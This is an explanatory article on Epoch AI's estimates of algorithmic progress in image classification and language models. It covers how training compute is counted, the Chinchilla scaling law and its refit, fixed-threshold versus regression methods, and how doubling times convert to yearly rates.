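# Epoch AI's estimates of algorithmic progress in image classification and language models

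## Training compute as the unit of software progress

In machine learning, algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance. It comes from better network designs, better training procedures and better rules for choosing a model's size. Software progress is a broader term that also includes reductions from better training data.

Two studies by Epoch AI and co-authors estimated how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated that this requirement halves every nine months for image classification, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated a halving time of about eight months for language models, with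 an interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Moore's law, a rule of thumb for computer hardware, implies a doubling every two years, so if both estimates are right, software has improved a good deal faster than chips.

### Counting operations

A neural network contains many adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a computer runs examples through the network, compares the output with the right answer, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) in that process.

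Most papers on image classifiers do not report total training compute, so Erdil and Besiroglu estimated it. They took the number of operations in one forward pass of one image and multiplied it by three, because the backward pass, which computes the corrections to the model's weights, takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. They then multiplied by the number of images and the number of epochs (complete passes through the training set). Where a paper lacked those details, they multiplied the training time by the number of chips and the chips' peak speed, often assuming that the chips ran at 30% of that speed.

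For language models, training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a 2022 model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

Although developers ultimately care about money, software progress is measured in operations because the price of training also reflects better chips, cheaper cloud rental and fuller use of each chip. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), an OpenAI study, cites a public contest in which entrants cut the cost of training a classifier to a set accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. The study puts the fall in operations for the same accuracy at a factor of 10.

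Counting operations misses savings from lower-precision arithmetic and from code that keeps the chips busier. It also covers only the final training run, not the failed and exploratory runs before it. Omitting faster code may not matter much, since Gundlach found in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* that improvements in FLOP track improvements in running time well.

### Accuracy, loss and the scaling law

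Progress in image classification is measured on ImageNet, which has over 14 million annotated images in more than 20,000 categories, according to *What can robotics research learn from computer vision research?* (2020). Since 2010, researchers have competed on a subset with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 categories. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which a classifier's first guess is right. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the right label is among its first five guesses.

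AlexNet is the most important model here. In 2012 it beat its competitors by about 11 percentage points (*The Benchmarking Epistemology*, 2025) and started the wave of interest in neural networks that continues today. Later work uses AlexNet's accuracy, about 63% top-1, as a baseline.

Language models are instead scored on how well they predict text. At each point in a text, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The cross-entropy loss, or loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. Perplexity is e raised to the loss and is easier to picture. A model that always gives the true next token a probability of 5% has a loss of 3.0 and a perplexity of 20, as if it were choosing at random among 20 equally likely tokens. Ho and colleagues used perplexity on two collections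 of Wikipedia articles and on Penn Treebank, an older text collection, because researchers have reported those scores for many years.

A scaling law is a fitted formula that links loss to the resources that went into training. The one behind both Epoch AI studies comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted

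L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss and E, A, B, α and β are constants. E is the loss that would remain for a perfect predictor, since natural text is never fully predictable. The term with N is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and the term with D is the penalty for having seen a finite amount of text. Both penalties shrink as the model or the data grows, but slowly, because the exponents are well below 1.

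The constants in the original paper are slightly off. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published figure and refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had also rounded the exponent β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which is enough to inflate the data penalty by about 13% for a typical training set. The refit gives

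L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and it implies that a developer gets the most from a budget with around 20 tokens for each parameter. That is the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues had in fact used for Chinchilla, while their published constants implied about 70.

For a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, the best split under the formula is a model of about 2.8 billion parameters trained on 60 billion tokens. The loss is then 2.31, or a perplexity of about 10. Of that loss, 1.82 comes from the unpredictability of text, 0.25 from the finite model and 0.24 from the finite data. Doubling the budget and splitting it well again lowers the loss to 2.25, and the next doubling lowers it by a little less.

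Ho and colleagues estimated progress only in pre-training, the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Post-training is whatever developers do to the model afterwards, such as training it further on chosen examples or teaching it to use a web browser. The eight-month estimate excludes, for example, the gain from prompting a model to reason step by step.

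### Compute-equivalent gain

A drop in loss from 2.31 to 2.25 means little to most people, and it is hard to compare with a gain of a few points of accuracy on ImageNet. Accuracy gains are also hard to compare with each other. Hernandez and Brown point out that going from 94.99% to 99.99% is far more impressive than going from 89% to 94%, although both are gains of five points. Researchers therefore express improvements as the amount of additional training compute that would have produced them.

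*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) named the result the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation starts with a model trained in the ordinary way with compute C, divided as well as possible between model size and data. A second model, trained with the same compute plus the innovation, performs better. If the ordinary method would need compute C′ to match that performance, the gain is C′/C. In the example above, the ordinary method needs 2 × 10²¹ FLOP to reach a loss of 2.25. A new training procedure that reached the same loss with 10²¹ FLOP would have a compute-equivalent gain of 2.

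The size of the gain depends on the task as well as the innovation. Davidson and colleagues applied the measure to post-training, including Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On benchmarks of factual knowledge and arithmetic, Toolformer beat GPT-3, which had used about 20 times more training compute, so the gain there is more than 20. On question answering, the larger model it beat had used only about 7 times more. The gain varied even more for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained further on examples of people following instructions. It was above 3,900 for following instructions and zero on many standard language benchmarks.

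Most of those figures are also lower bounds, because the researchers had no budget to train models themselves. They searched published results for a larger model that the improved one had beaten, and the true equivalent could be even larger.

### Effective compute and yearly rates

If training methods become more efficient, a developer who uses the same compute as last year gets the performance of a larger run with last year's methods. Effective compute is the physical training compute multiplied by the factor by which efficiency has improved since a baseline date. For example, a run of 4 × 10²¹ FLOP with methods three times as efficient as those at the baseline has an effective compute of 12 × 10²¹ FLOP.

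Hernandez and Brown combined two trends to estimate how much effective compute grew between 2012 and 2018. The compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold, and they measured a 25-fold gain in efficiency, so effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. They called this section of their paper speculative. The comparison is with a 2012 model scaled up with more parameters, more data and some tuning, "but nothing more clever than that". Nobody trained such a model at the scale of 2018. Claims about effective compute nearly always rely on a hypothetical training run like this, and they are harder to check when they compare models further apart in time.

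The rate of algorithmic progress is usually given as a doubling time, the number of months it takes algorithmic progress to double effective compute. The compute needed for fixed performance halves in the same time. With a doubling time of T months, algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by 2^(12/T) each year.

| Doubling time | Factor per year | Factor over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8 | about 33,000 |
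| 9 months | 2.5 | about 10,000 |
| 16 months | 1.7 | about 180 |

The last column shows why people argue over a difference of a few months. For image classifiers, the interval around the headline estimate is 4 to 25 months, which corresponds to a yearly gain of between 8-fold and 1.4-fold. For language models, the interval is 5 to 14 months, or between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold a year.

Many people quote yearly factors, so it is also useful to convert these to doubling times. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares Epoch AI's eight-month doubling time with a guess of about 4 times a year from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and an estimate of about 3 times a year from a study of open models. Those rates correspond to doubling times of about 6 and 7½ months. The three figures look close, but over five years a six-month doubling time yields about a 1,000-fold improvement and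 an eight-month one about 180-fold.

### The fixed-threshold method

The most direct way to measure software progress is to pick a level of performance and track how the training compute needed to reach it falls. Hernandez and Brown did this for AlexNet's accuracy, which was 79.1% top-5 in the version they trained.

Hernandez and Brown trained open-source versions of 15 well-known image classifiers for 90 epochs each, mostly with the suggested settings, and added up the operations each one used through the epoch when it first reached AlexNet's accuracy. AlexNet needed 90 epochs. EfficientNet-b0, a 2019 design, needed 4 and used about half as many operations per image, according to figures from its developers. With 22 times fewer epochs and half the operations per epoch, it required 44 times less compute. That is about five and a half halvings in seven years, and Hernandez and Brown estimate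 one halving every 16 months.

At each date, only the model that needed the least training compute to reach AlexNet's accuracy counts towards the trend. VGG-11, for instance, had a higher final accuracy than AlexNet but needed more compute to reach AlexNet's, so it is excluded. The record passed from AlexNet to GoogLeNet, with a 4.3-fold gain, then to MobileNet with 11-fold, to two versions of ShuffleNet with 21-fold and 25-fold, and finally to EfficientNet.

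The same method gave faster rates for other tasks. On a standard test of English-to-French translation, the 2017 transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, matched a 2014 system called Seq2Seq with 61 times less compute, so the compute needed halved every six months. Hernandez and Brown also found an 8-fold gain in about a year for programs that play Go, and a 5-fold gain in two months for the video game Dota. They advised against interpreting those two gains in the same way as the others, because each came from one research group over a short time.

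The method needs no statistical model, and anyone can repeat the arithmetic, but small choices can change the results a lot. AlexNet had reached 78.8% after 62 of its 90 epochs. Hernandez and Brown calculated that if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold, so lowering the target by 0.3 percentage points removes almost a third of the measured progress.

Measured efficiency also depends on the training settings. At first, many of the newer models reached AlexNet's level at exactly epoch 31, when the standard schedule cut the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) by a factor of ten. When Hernandez and Brown replaced the sudden cut with a gradual decline, measured efficiency often rose 2- to 4-fold, without meaningfully changing the models' final accuracy.

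### How the threshold changes the answer

Hernandez and Brown worried that their result might depend on their choice of target, so they also measured progress at the accuracy of ResNet-50, a stronger model from 2015. They found a 10-fold gain and a halving time of 17 months, close to the 16 months they had found with their original target.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculated the halving time at five levels of top-1 accuracy, and the longest was more than ten times the shortest. The last column gives the yearly factors, calculated with the conversion above.

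| Target accuracy (top-1) | Halving time | Factor per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 months | 2.9 |
| 70% | 7.46 months | 3.0 |
| 80% | 6.71 months | 3.5 |
| 84% | 5.35 months | 4.7 |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000 |

A 250,000-fold gain in the efficiency of image classifiers in one year is implausible. The halving time hardly changes for targets between 60% and 80%, which fits the check with ResNet-50, a model in that range. Nearly all of the spread comes from the last row, a target that the best models could barely reach. Few models reach it, and presumably all of them are recent, so the slope is estimated from a handful of points close together in time.

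A more fundamental reason, which more data would not remove, is that an old method may approach a hard target extremely slowly or never reach it. The compute it would need then grows without limit, and so does the apparent gain from the method that replaced it.

Before 2022, most developers of large language models trained on roughly 300 billion tokens and used any extra compute to add parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues showed that data and parameters should grow together. The scaling law, with the constants corrected by Besiroglu and colleagues, gives the following compute requirements for the old and new methods to reach a given loss.

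| Target loss | Old method (300 billion tokens) | New method (balanced growth) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.05 | 6.9 × 10²² FLOP | 6.4 × 10²² FLOP | 1.1 |
| 2.00 | 4.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 2 |
| 1.97 | 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6.8 × 10²³ FLOP | 10 |
| 1.96 | 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 44 |
| 1.94 | out of reach | 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | infinite |

The innovation is the same in every row. With 300 billion tokens, the data penalty is fixed at 0.13, so adding parameters cannot bring the loss below 1.95. A researcher who chose a target loss of 2.05 would conclude that the new rule was worth almost nothing, because the old method needs only slightly more compute to reach it. One who chose 1.96 would report a 44-fold advance. One who chose 1.94 would attribute all the progress to algorithms, because scaling up the old method could not reach that loss.

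So algorithmic progress looks small when measured against an easy target and enormous against a hard one, as Erdil and Besiroglu argued. There is no correct target. The example also suggests that some gains depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, traces much of the measured progress in language models to such gains.

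Hernandez and Brown measure progress only after a capability exists, so their 44-fold figure omits any compute saved in first reaching it. AlexNet in 2012 did something no earlier system could do, and matching it by scaling up the previous approach might have taken a vast amount of compute. In Go, they suggested, enlarging DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games, might have taken 1,000 times more compute, or even more, to reach the level of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players. They concluded that their approach underestimates progress. That is plausible, but the size of the underestimate is undefined because it depends on how far one is willing to extend an old method that nobody would have used at that scale.

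### Language models and recent estimates

Ho and colleagues first tried fixed thresholds on language models. They took three reference models, looked for later ones with about the same loss, and fitted a line to the falling training compute. The compute needed halved every 14.9 months for the level of Megatron-LM, every 5.9 months for GPT-2 and every 6.9 months for Gopher, equivalent to yearly reductions of 1.7-fold, 4.1-fold and 3.3-fold.

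This scatter does not follow the pattern from ImageNet. Gopher's level is by far the hardest, with losses between 1.87 and 2.32, but its rate falls in the middle. The bands for Megatron-LM (2.87 to 3.06) and GPT-2 (2.79 to 2.93) overlap, but their halving times differ by a factor of 2.5. Difficulty can hardly explain that difference. A more likely cause is that few models have both the right loss and a known training compute, which the method requires. Ho and colleagues did not rely on the method because its results depend on the reference level and because there are too few usable models.

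Thresholds are still used, partly because the frontier changes too fast for any one benchmark to last. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied them to models released from 2023 to 2025. Using Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and a composite capability score, the analysis found the models that set successive records for the least training compute at each capability level, then fitted a line through each level's records. It included post-training, so one would expect faster progress than a halving of required compute every eight months. The median slope was 16-fold a year, while an average of the same slopes, using weights the author chose by judgement, was 60-fold.

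Estimates of software progress based on a single pair of models can be badly wrong. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) mentions that GPT-5 performed similarly to Grok 4, came out about a month later, and used around 5 times less training compute. A 5-fold gain every month would compound to 5¹², or about 240 million-fold, in a year. That result is easy to reject, but an error of a factor of two or three is hard to detect with only four or five points on each line.

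Erdil and Besiroglu, and later Ho and colleagues, dropped the threshold and fitted one formula, modelled on the scaling law, to all the models in a dataset at once, whatever level each had reached. This regression estimates the rate of progress that best accounts for all the scores together, given each model's resources and publication date. It can use both a weak early model and a strong recent one, even if no other model matches either of them, and the researchers don't have to choose an accuracy level at which to compare models. But they do have to choose the shape of the formula in advance, and both studies assumed that progress runs at a constant exponential rate.

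## The ImageNet regression

Erdil and Besiroglu released their study of image classifiers in December 2022 and last revised it in August 2023. The headline estimate and its interval match those in *Revisiting algorithmic progress* (2022), the summary they published with the first version.

### The dataset

The data grew out of an earlier survey, *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020), which reviewed 1,058 papers to see how much the performance of neural networks depends on computing power. Many of those papers gave no details about computation, and the main analysis of image classifiers counted the operations in a single pass through the network, not in the whole training run. In that data, halving the error rate takes roughly 500 times more computation.

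Thompson and colleagues also added a simple time trend and found that three years of better algorithms had the same effect as a tenfold increase in computing power, which is equivalent to doubling computing power about every 11 months. Their regression was much cruder than the one Erdil and Besiroglu later ran.

Erdil and Besiroglu extended the ImageNet part of this collection to 124 classifiers, taking at most three of the best models from any one paper. They left out re-implementations of older networks because they found the reported accuracies unreliable and because a re-implementation may benefit from libraries and compilers newer than the original network. They also left out networks designed by automated search (neural architecture search), since those probably respond differently to extra compute.

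That last rule would exclude EfficientNet, the network behind Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain, because its developers credited much of its performance to such a search. Without EfficientNet, the record in Hernandez and Brown is a 25-fold gain by 2018, which is still one halving about every 15 or 16 months.

The data include each classifier at the scale its developers used. Erdil and Besiroglu wanted this because small-scale tests would miss the advantage of designs that do better only in large training runs. They cite an exercise in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used modern techniques to update a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. This cut its error rate by more than half with no extra data or compute. But a miniature version of the Vision Transformer, a much newer design, did badly when Karpathy restricted it to the compute of the 1989 network.

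### Two ways to estimate compute

Nearly all of the regression's results depend on the estimates of training compute. AlexNet is a good test case for these estimates because both of Erdil and Besiroglu's methods can be applied to it. They estimate its training compute at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

The first method counts operations. A total of 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations implies about 1.4 billion to classify one image, given 1.28 million images, 90 epochs and a factor of three to include the backward pass.

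The second method uses training time. AlexNet trained on two GPUs for five to six days, according to Thompson and colleagues. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* gives the average peak speed of the chips used in 2012 papers as 1.58 trillion operations per second. If the chips ran at 30% of that speed for five and a half days, the total is

2 × 475,200 seconds × 1.58 × 10¹² × 0.3 ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

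The estimates agree very well, though this is somewhat lucky. Epoch AI recommends assuming 40% for networks other than large language models, which would give 6.0 × 10¹⁷, and the true figure ranged from 30% to 75% in its own experiments with image networks on single GPUs. A careless reading of a paper can also put the first method off by a factor of two, because some authors count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation and others count it as two.

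If every compute estimate is too high by the same factor, the estimated rate of progress stays the same because only the starting level shifts. Errors that vary from one classifier to the next add noise. Errors that drift over time are the most serious because they bias the estimated rate. For instance, if developers learn to keep their chips busier, a fixed assumption of 30% utilization makes recent training runs look smaller than they were, and the regression attributes the difference to better algorithms.

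### The formula

Accuracy can't go above 100%, so a straight line describes it poorly. Erdil and Besiroglu used the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. For example, σ(0) is 0.5, σ(2) is 0.88 and σ(4) is 0.98. Their formula for top-1 accuracy, P, is the product of two such shares:

P = σ(C) × σ(D)

C = α₁ + α_year × t + α_compute × ln(compute)

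D = β₁ + β_year × t + β_data × ln(images)

C is a score for effective compute, D is a score for effective data, and t is the number of years since 2012. Compute and the number of images are expressed as multiples of what AlexNet used, so for AlexNet both logarithms are zero and only α₁ and β₁ remain.

| Coefficient | What it measures | Estimate | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| α₁ | AlexNet's compute score | 0.889 | 0.584 to 1.920 |
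| α_year | Yearly rise in the compute score | 0.159 | 0.028 to 0.212 |
| α_compute | Effect of more compute | 0.154 | 0.075 to 0.229 |
| β₁ | AlexNet's data score | 1.783 | 1.194 to 2.315 |
| β_year | Yearly rise in the data score | 0.019 | −0.036 to 0.089 |
| β_data | Effect of more images | 0.063 | 0.038 to 0.089 |

The confidence level of the intervals is unclear. The heading in the paper labels them 95%, but the text next to it describes 90% intervals.

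With these numbers, AlexNet's predicted accuracy is σ(0.889) × σ(1.783) = 0.709 × 0.856, or 60.7%, compared with an actual accuracy of about 63%. Doubling its compute would raise the prediction to 62.5%, while doubling its images would raise it only to 61.0%.

The formula also has a noise term, which allows for classifiers that do better or worse than their resources and date would suggest. The paper gives the spread of this noise as −2.16, which must be a logarithm, since a spread can't be negative. In that case, if the formula predicted an accuracy of 80%, the classifier's actual accuracy would typically differ by about two percentage points.

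The formula multiplies the two shares, so either one can limit a classifier's accuracy. With AlexNet's images and unlimited compute, a developer in 2012 could have pushed σ(C) to 1, but accuracy would have stopped at 85.6%, the value of σ(D). The yearly trend in D raises that limit slowly, to 87.6% by 2021. Erdil and Besiroglu mention a 2021 network that reached around 87% without additional training images, close to a limit that, under the fitted formula, takes infinite compute to reach. The noise term can account for one such case, but it is a reason not to rely on the data half of the formula.

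The overall ceiling is even less realistic, because predicted accuracy approaches 100% with unlimited compute and data. Some test images are mislabeled, but the ImageNet formula has no term for error that no amount of training can remove, like the constant E in the scaling law for language models. This omission probably matters little within the range the data covers, but it would matter a lot when predicting what it takes to get from 95% to 99% accuracy.

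### The link to scaling laws

The formula looks unlike the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, but for accurate classifiers the two nearly coincide. When x is large, σ(x) is close to 1 − e^−x. Accuracy is then roughly

P ≈ (1 − e^−C) × (1 − e^−D) ≈ 1 − e^−C − e^−D

The second step drops the product of the two small terms. Writing out C and D gives the error rate:

1 − P ≈ A(t)/compute^0.154 + B(t)/images^0.063

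This formula has the same form as the law for language models, with one penalty for limited compute and another for limited data, each shrinking as a power of the resource. Erdil and Besiroglu used compute where Hoffmann and colleagues had used the number of parameters, because compute fitted their data better. They also replaced the constants A and B with terms that shrink every year to represent algorithmic progress. A(t) is e^−(0.889 + 0.159t), and B(t) is e^−(1.783 + 0.019t).

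The approximation is bad for weak classifiers but much better for strong ones. For AlexNet, it gives an error of 58%, while the full formula gives 39%. For a 2022 classifier with 10,000 times AlexNet's compute and 200 times its images, the approximation gives 12.0% and the full formula 10.9%.

The yearly terms rest on the strong assumption that a year of progress multiplies effective compute by the same factor in every year and for every classifier, large or small. Erdil and Besiroglu defend the constant rate as a compromise. Estimating efficiency separately for each year would reflect the history more accurately, but most of the 124 classifiers come from the later years, so the estimates for the early years would be nearly useless. They warn readers not to conclude that the pace really was constant, since the data can't show whether it was.

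### Why the fit needed priors

The regression estimates six coefficients and a noise term from 124 classifiers, which is difficult because the classifiers resemble one another. More than half trained on the same 1.28 million images, so they contain no information about the effect of changing the number of images.

When Erdil and Besiroglu fitted the formula by maximum likelihood, which picks the coefficients that make the observed accuracies most probable, the data coefficients sometimes came out at unrealistic values. This happened in about 5% of their bootstrap runs. (A bootstrap refits the formula to many random resamples of the dataset, to see how far the answer moves.)

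Erdil and Besiroglu therefore added priors, which are assumptions about plausible values made before looking at the data. Each prior is a bell curve centred on zero, with a variance of 1 for the two starting levels and 0.09 for the four slopes. The fit then balances matching the accuracies against keeping the coefficients small. They chose the variances by repeatedly leaving one classifier out, fitting the formula to the rest, and checking how well it predicted the missing one.

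Using these priors probably doesn't amount to assuming the answer for the compute half of the formula. The standard errors of α_year and α_compute are both 0.045, so the priors are nearly seven times as wide as the uncertainty that remains after the fit, and they should shrink the two estimates towards zero by only a few percent. The doubling time depends on the ratio of the two, so even that small effect mostly cancels. The priors matter more for the data half, where they partly make up for the dataset's limited size and variety.

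A simpler formula would have been easier to estimate precisely, but it could not have separated progress that saves compute from progress that saves data.

### From coefficients to nine months

The doubling time takes one line of algebra. Taking α_compute outside the brackets turns the compute score into

C = α₁ + α_compute × ln(compute × e^(t × α_year/α_compute))

The product inside the logarithm is effective compute: the physical operations multiplied by a factor that grows every year. That factor has doubled once t × α_year/α_compute equals ln 2. In months, the doubling time is

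12 × ln 2 × α_compute/α_year = 12 × 0.693 × 0.154/0.159 ≈ 8.1

Doubling the compute adds 0.107 to the score, and a year of progress adds 0.159, so a doubling raises the score as much as 0.67 years of progress.

The published doubling time is 8.95 months, rather than the 8.1 months given by the best-fitting coefficients, because Erdil and Besiroglu calculated a doubling time in each bootstrap run and reported the average. The calculation divides by α_year, so runs in which α_year is close to zero raise the average more than fast runs lower it. With α_compute held at 0.154, the doubling time would be 46 months at the bottom of α_year's interval (0.028) and 6 months at the top (0.212). The 95% interval for the doubling time is 3.55 to 25.40 months.

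### What "100.96%" means

Erdil and Besiroglu also express the result as a yearly rate, which is easy to misread. They write that algorithmic innovation expands the effective compute budget by the equivalent of 100.96% each year. Most readers would take this to mean that the budget slightly more than doubles each year, for a doubling time of 12 months.

But the figure is α_year/α_compute, the exponent in the formula above, so it is a logarithmic rate. To get the yearly factor one has to raise e to that power, and e^1.0096 is about 2.7. The corresponding doubling time is 8.2 months. (The rounded coefficients give a rate of 1.03 and a factor of 2.8. The published rate is presumably another bootstrap average.)

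The same paper converts Hernandez and Brown's 16 months into growth of 68.2% a year. That figure is an ordinary percentage, while 100.96% is a logarithmic rate, so the two are not directly comparable. The two rates are 68% and 174% as ordinary percentages, or 52% and 101% as logarithmic rates.

Later work gives the estimate in other units. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation might affect the economy, puts it at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 2.5. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which draws on the ImageNet study among others, uses natural-log points, in which a doubling every nine months is 0.92 a year.

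The logarithmic rate has a 95% interval of 24.60% to 215.18%, or 1.3-fold to 8.6-fold a year. This does not quite match the interval for the doubling time, although the two quantities are inversely proportional. A rate of 24.60% implies a doubling time of 34 months, but the slow end of the doubling-time interval is 25 months. The fast ends are closer, at 3.9 and 3.55 months. The two intervals may come from different sets of resamples. The paper mentions 100 resamples for the coefficients, and with so few, each end of a 95% interval depends on two or three of them.

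### Saving compute and saving data

The formula has two yearly trends because a new method can help in two ways. Compute-augmenting progress has the same effect as a larger compute budget. For example, a new network design might reach the old accuracy with half the operations. Data-augmenting progress has the same effect as a larger training set, so a new training procedure might need only one million images to match the accuracy that older ones reached with two million.

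Hernandez and Brown use "data efficiency" differently from Erdil and Besiroglu, which is slightly confusing. They split each gain into fewer epochs and fewer operations per epoch, and call the first part data efficiency. EfficientNet needed far fewer epochs than AlexNet but trained on the same images, so in Erdil and Besiroglu's terms the reduction in epochs saved compute, not data.

Nearly all the estimated progress was compute-augmenting. The yearly trend in the compute score is 0.159, and its interval excludes zero. The trend in the data score is 0.019, with an interval from −0.036 to 0.089, which is consistent with no progress.

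The regression doesn't show that data-augmenting progress was slow. Because β_data is so small, a given change in the score corresponds to a much larger change in images than in compute. The estimated logarithmic growth rate of effective data is 37.64% a year, or about 1.5-fold, with an interval from −46.95% to 134.46%. At the lower end, methods would have been getting worse at using data, so that a million images would be worth only as much as 630,000 a year earlier. At the upper end, effective data would have grown 3.8-fold a year, which is faster than the central estimate for effective compute. So many classifiers were trained on the same images that the regression has little variation in dataset size from which to estimate the rate.

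Erdil and Besiroglu also split the improvement between pairs of well-known classifiers into contributions from compute-augmenting and data-augmenting progress, because the rates alone don't show which did more for accuracy. The formula is not linear, and a small gain in effective data can matter a lot when data is the bottleneck. Compute-augmenting progress contributed between four and eleven times as much as data-augmenting progress. The 2022 summary gave its share more loosely as over 75% of algorithmic progress; a four-to-one ratio equals 80%.

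The ratio was highest between AlexNet and ResNet-50, at about eleven. Between AlexNet and ViT-e, a far larger and later model, it was six or seven. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that compute-saving innovations may have become relatively less important as budgets grew. But the decline comes from the shape of the logistic curve. Once σ(C) is near 1, raising C further adds little accuracy, however quickly C is rising. The decline can't be evidence that such innovations slowed down, because the formula fixes both yearly trends in advance.

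### The gap with the earlier estimate

The nine-month estimate is much shorter than Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, but its interval includes the longer figure. Erdil and Besiroglu describe the two results as consistent, though they give two reasons to expect a difference.

One explanation for the gap between the two studies' estimates is that AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target. Easy targets do generally make progress look slower, but this does not seem to explain much here. Hernandez and Brown found almost the same rate at the higher accuracy of ResNet-50. When Erdil and Besiroglu applied the threshold method themselves, they got a halving time of 7.7 months for a target of 60%, which is even easier than AlexNet's. That is less than half of Hernandez and Brown's halving time, from the same method at a similar accuracy, so the difference must come mostly from the data and from how each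 study counted compute.

Erdil and Besiroglu's other reason is that Hernandez and Brown retrained old networks with recent software, including much-improved libraries for running neural networks on GPUs. The new software makes an old network look better than it was, so the measured progress since then looks smaller. Erdil and Besiroglu avoided this by using only original results.

But faster libraries mainly reduce the time an operation takes, while both studies count operations. Faster code could affect the regression only through classifiers whose compute was estimated from training time. Those estimates assume a fixed 30% utilization, so code that uses more of the chip's capacity shortens training and makes the estimated compute too low. The paper doesn't give the number of such classifiers.

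A related and more convincing explanation is initialization, the random starting values of a network's parameters. Hernandez and Brown believed that the AlexNet they retrained had a better initialization than the original, which can reduce the number of epochs, and so the number of operations, that training needs. A more efficient baseline would make their 44-fold gain too low, though nobody has measured by how much.

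## The language-model regression

Ho and colleagues applied the ImageNet approach to language models. They released a preprint in March 2024 and published a revised version later that year at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Between the two versions, they rechecked their data, corrected errors and refitted the formula. Both versions put the doubling time at about eight months, but the underlying numbers changed considerably.

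### The dataset

The collection covers about 410 language models from 226 papers, dating from 2012 to 2023. Most of the scores come from the papers, and Ho and colleagues tested 25 models themselves. The scores are perplexities on WikiText-103, WikiText-2 and Penn Treebank. The two WikiText benchmarks use the same test articles but have different training sets and vocabularies.

The regression requires each model's perplexity, publication date, number of parameters and training set size, which were all available for about 231 models. Training set size counts each token once, however many times the model is trained on it. This is convenient because the number of passes through the data is unknown for around 90 of the models, but it causes problems later.

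Ho and colleagues excluded models that probably respond differently to scale, such as those that look up text in a database while predicting, those trained to imitate a larger model, and those designed automatically.

They also kept at most three models per paper. Models from one paper share code, data and authors, so if the formula underestimates one model's performance, it probably underestimates the others' too. The paper on OPT, a family of models from Meta, supplied 14. Treating those as 14 independent observations would make the regression's intervals too narrow.

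As a check, Ho and colleagues kept all the models and estimated the correlation between prediction errors within a paper at about 0.45, which they describe as not very strong. But with that correlation, 14 models from one paper provide about as much information about an average as two unrelated models, and three provide less than two unrelated models would. The limit therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The preprint's doubling time hardly changed under the alternative method (8.1 months instead of 8.4).

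### The formula

The starting point is the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, for a model with N parameters and D training tokens. Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with effective quantities that grow over time:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × t)

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g_N and g_D are yearly growth rates. If g_D is 0.9, for example, a billion tokens do as much for a 2021 model as 2.5 billion did for a 2020 model. Putting these quantities into the scaling law, and leaving out E, gives

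L = (A/N^α_param) × e^(−α_year × t) + (B/D^β_data) × e^(−β_year × t)

where α_year = α_param × g_N and β_year = β_data × g_D. The first penalty shrinks as developers add parameters and also as the years pass. The second does the same with data. A and B differ between benchmarks, since some text is harder to predict, while the exponents and yearly rates are the same for all three.

Taken literally, the formula implies that all developers have equally good algorithms in a given year. Whitfill (2025) objects in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that Anthropic then couldn't have better algorithms than xAI, and neither company could have better algorithms than academics. The yearly rates are at best an average across developers.

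Leaving out E is also unrealistic, because it implies that a large enough model could predict text perfectly. Ho and colleagues omitted it because they could not estimate it precisely from their data. When they included it, their estimate was roughly zero, whereas Besiroglu and colleagues had found 1.82 for the training text of Hoffmann and colleagues. Including E barely changed the doubling time, but Ho and colleagues warn against using their coefficients to decide how to scale a model.

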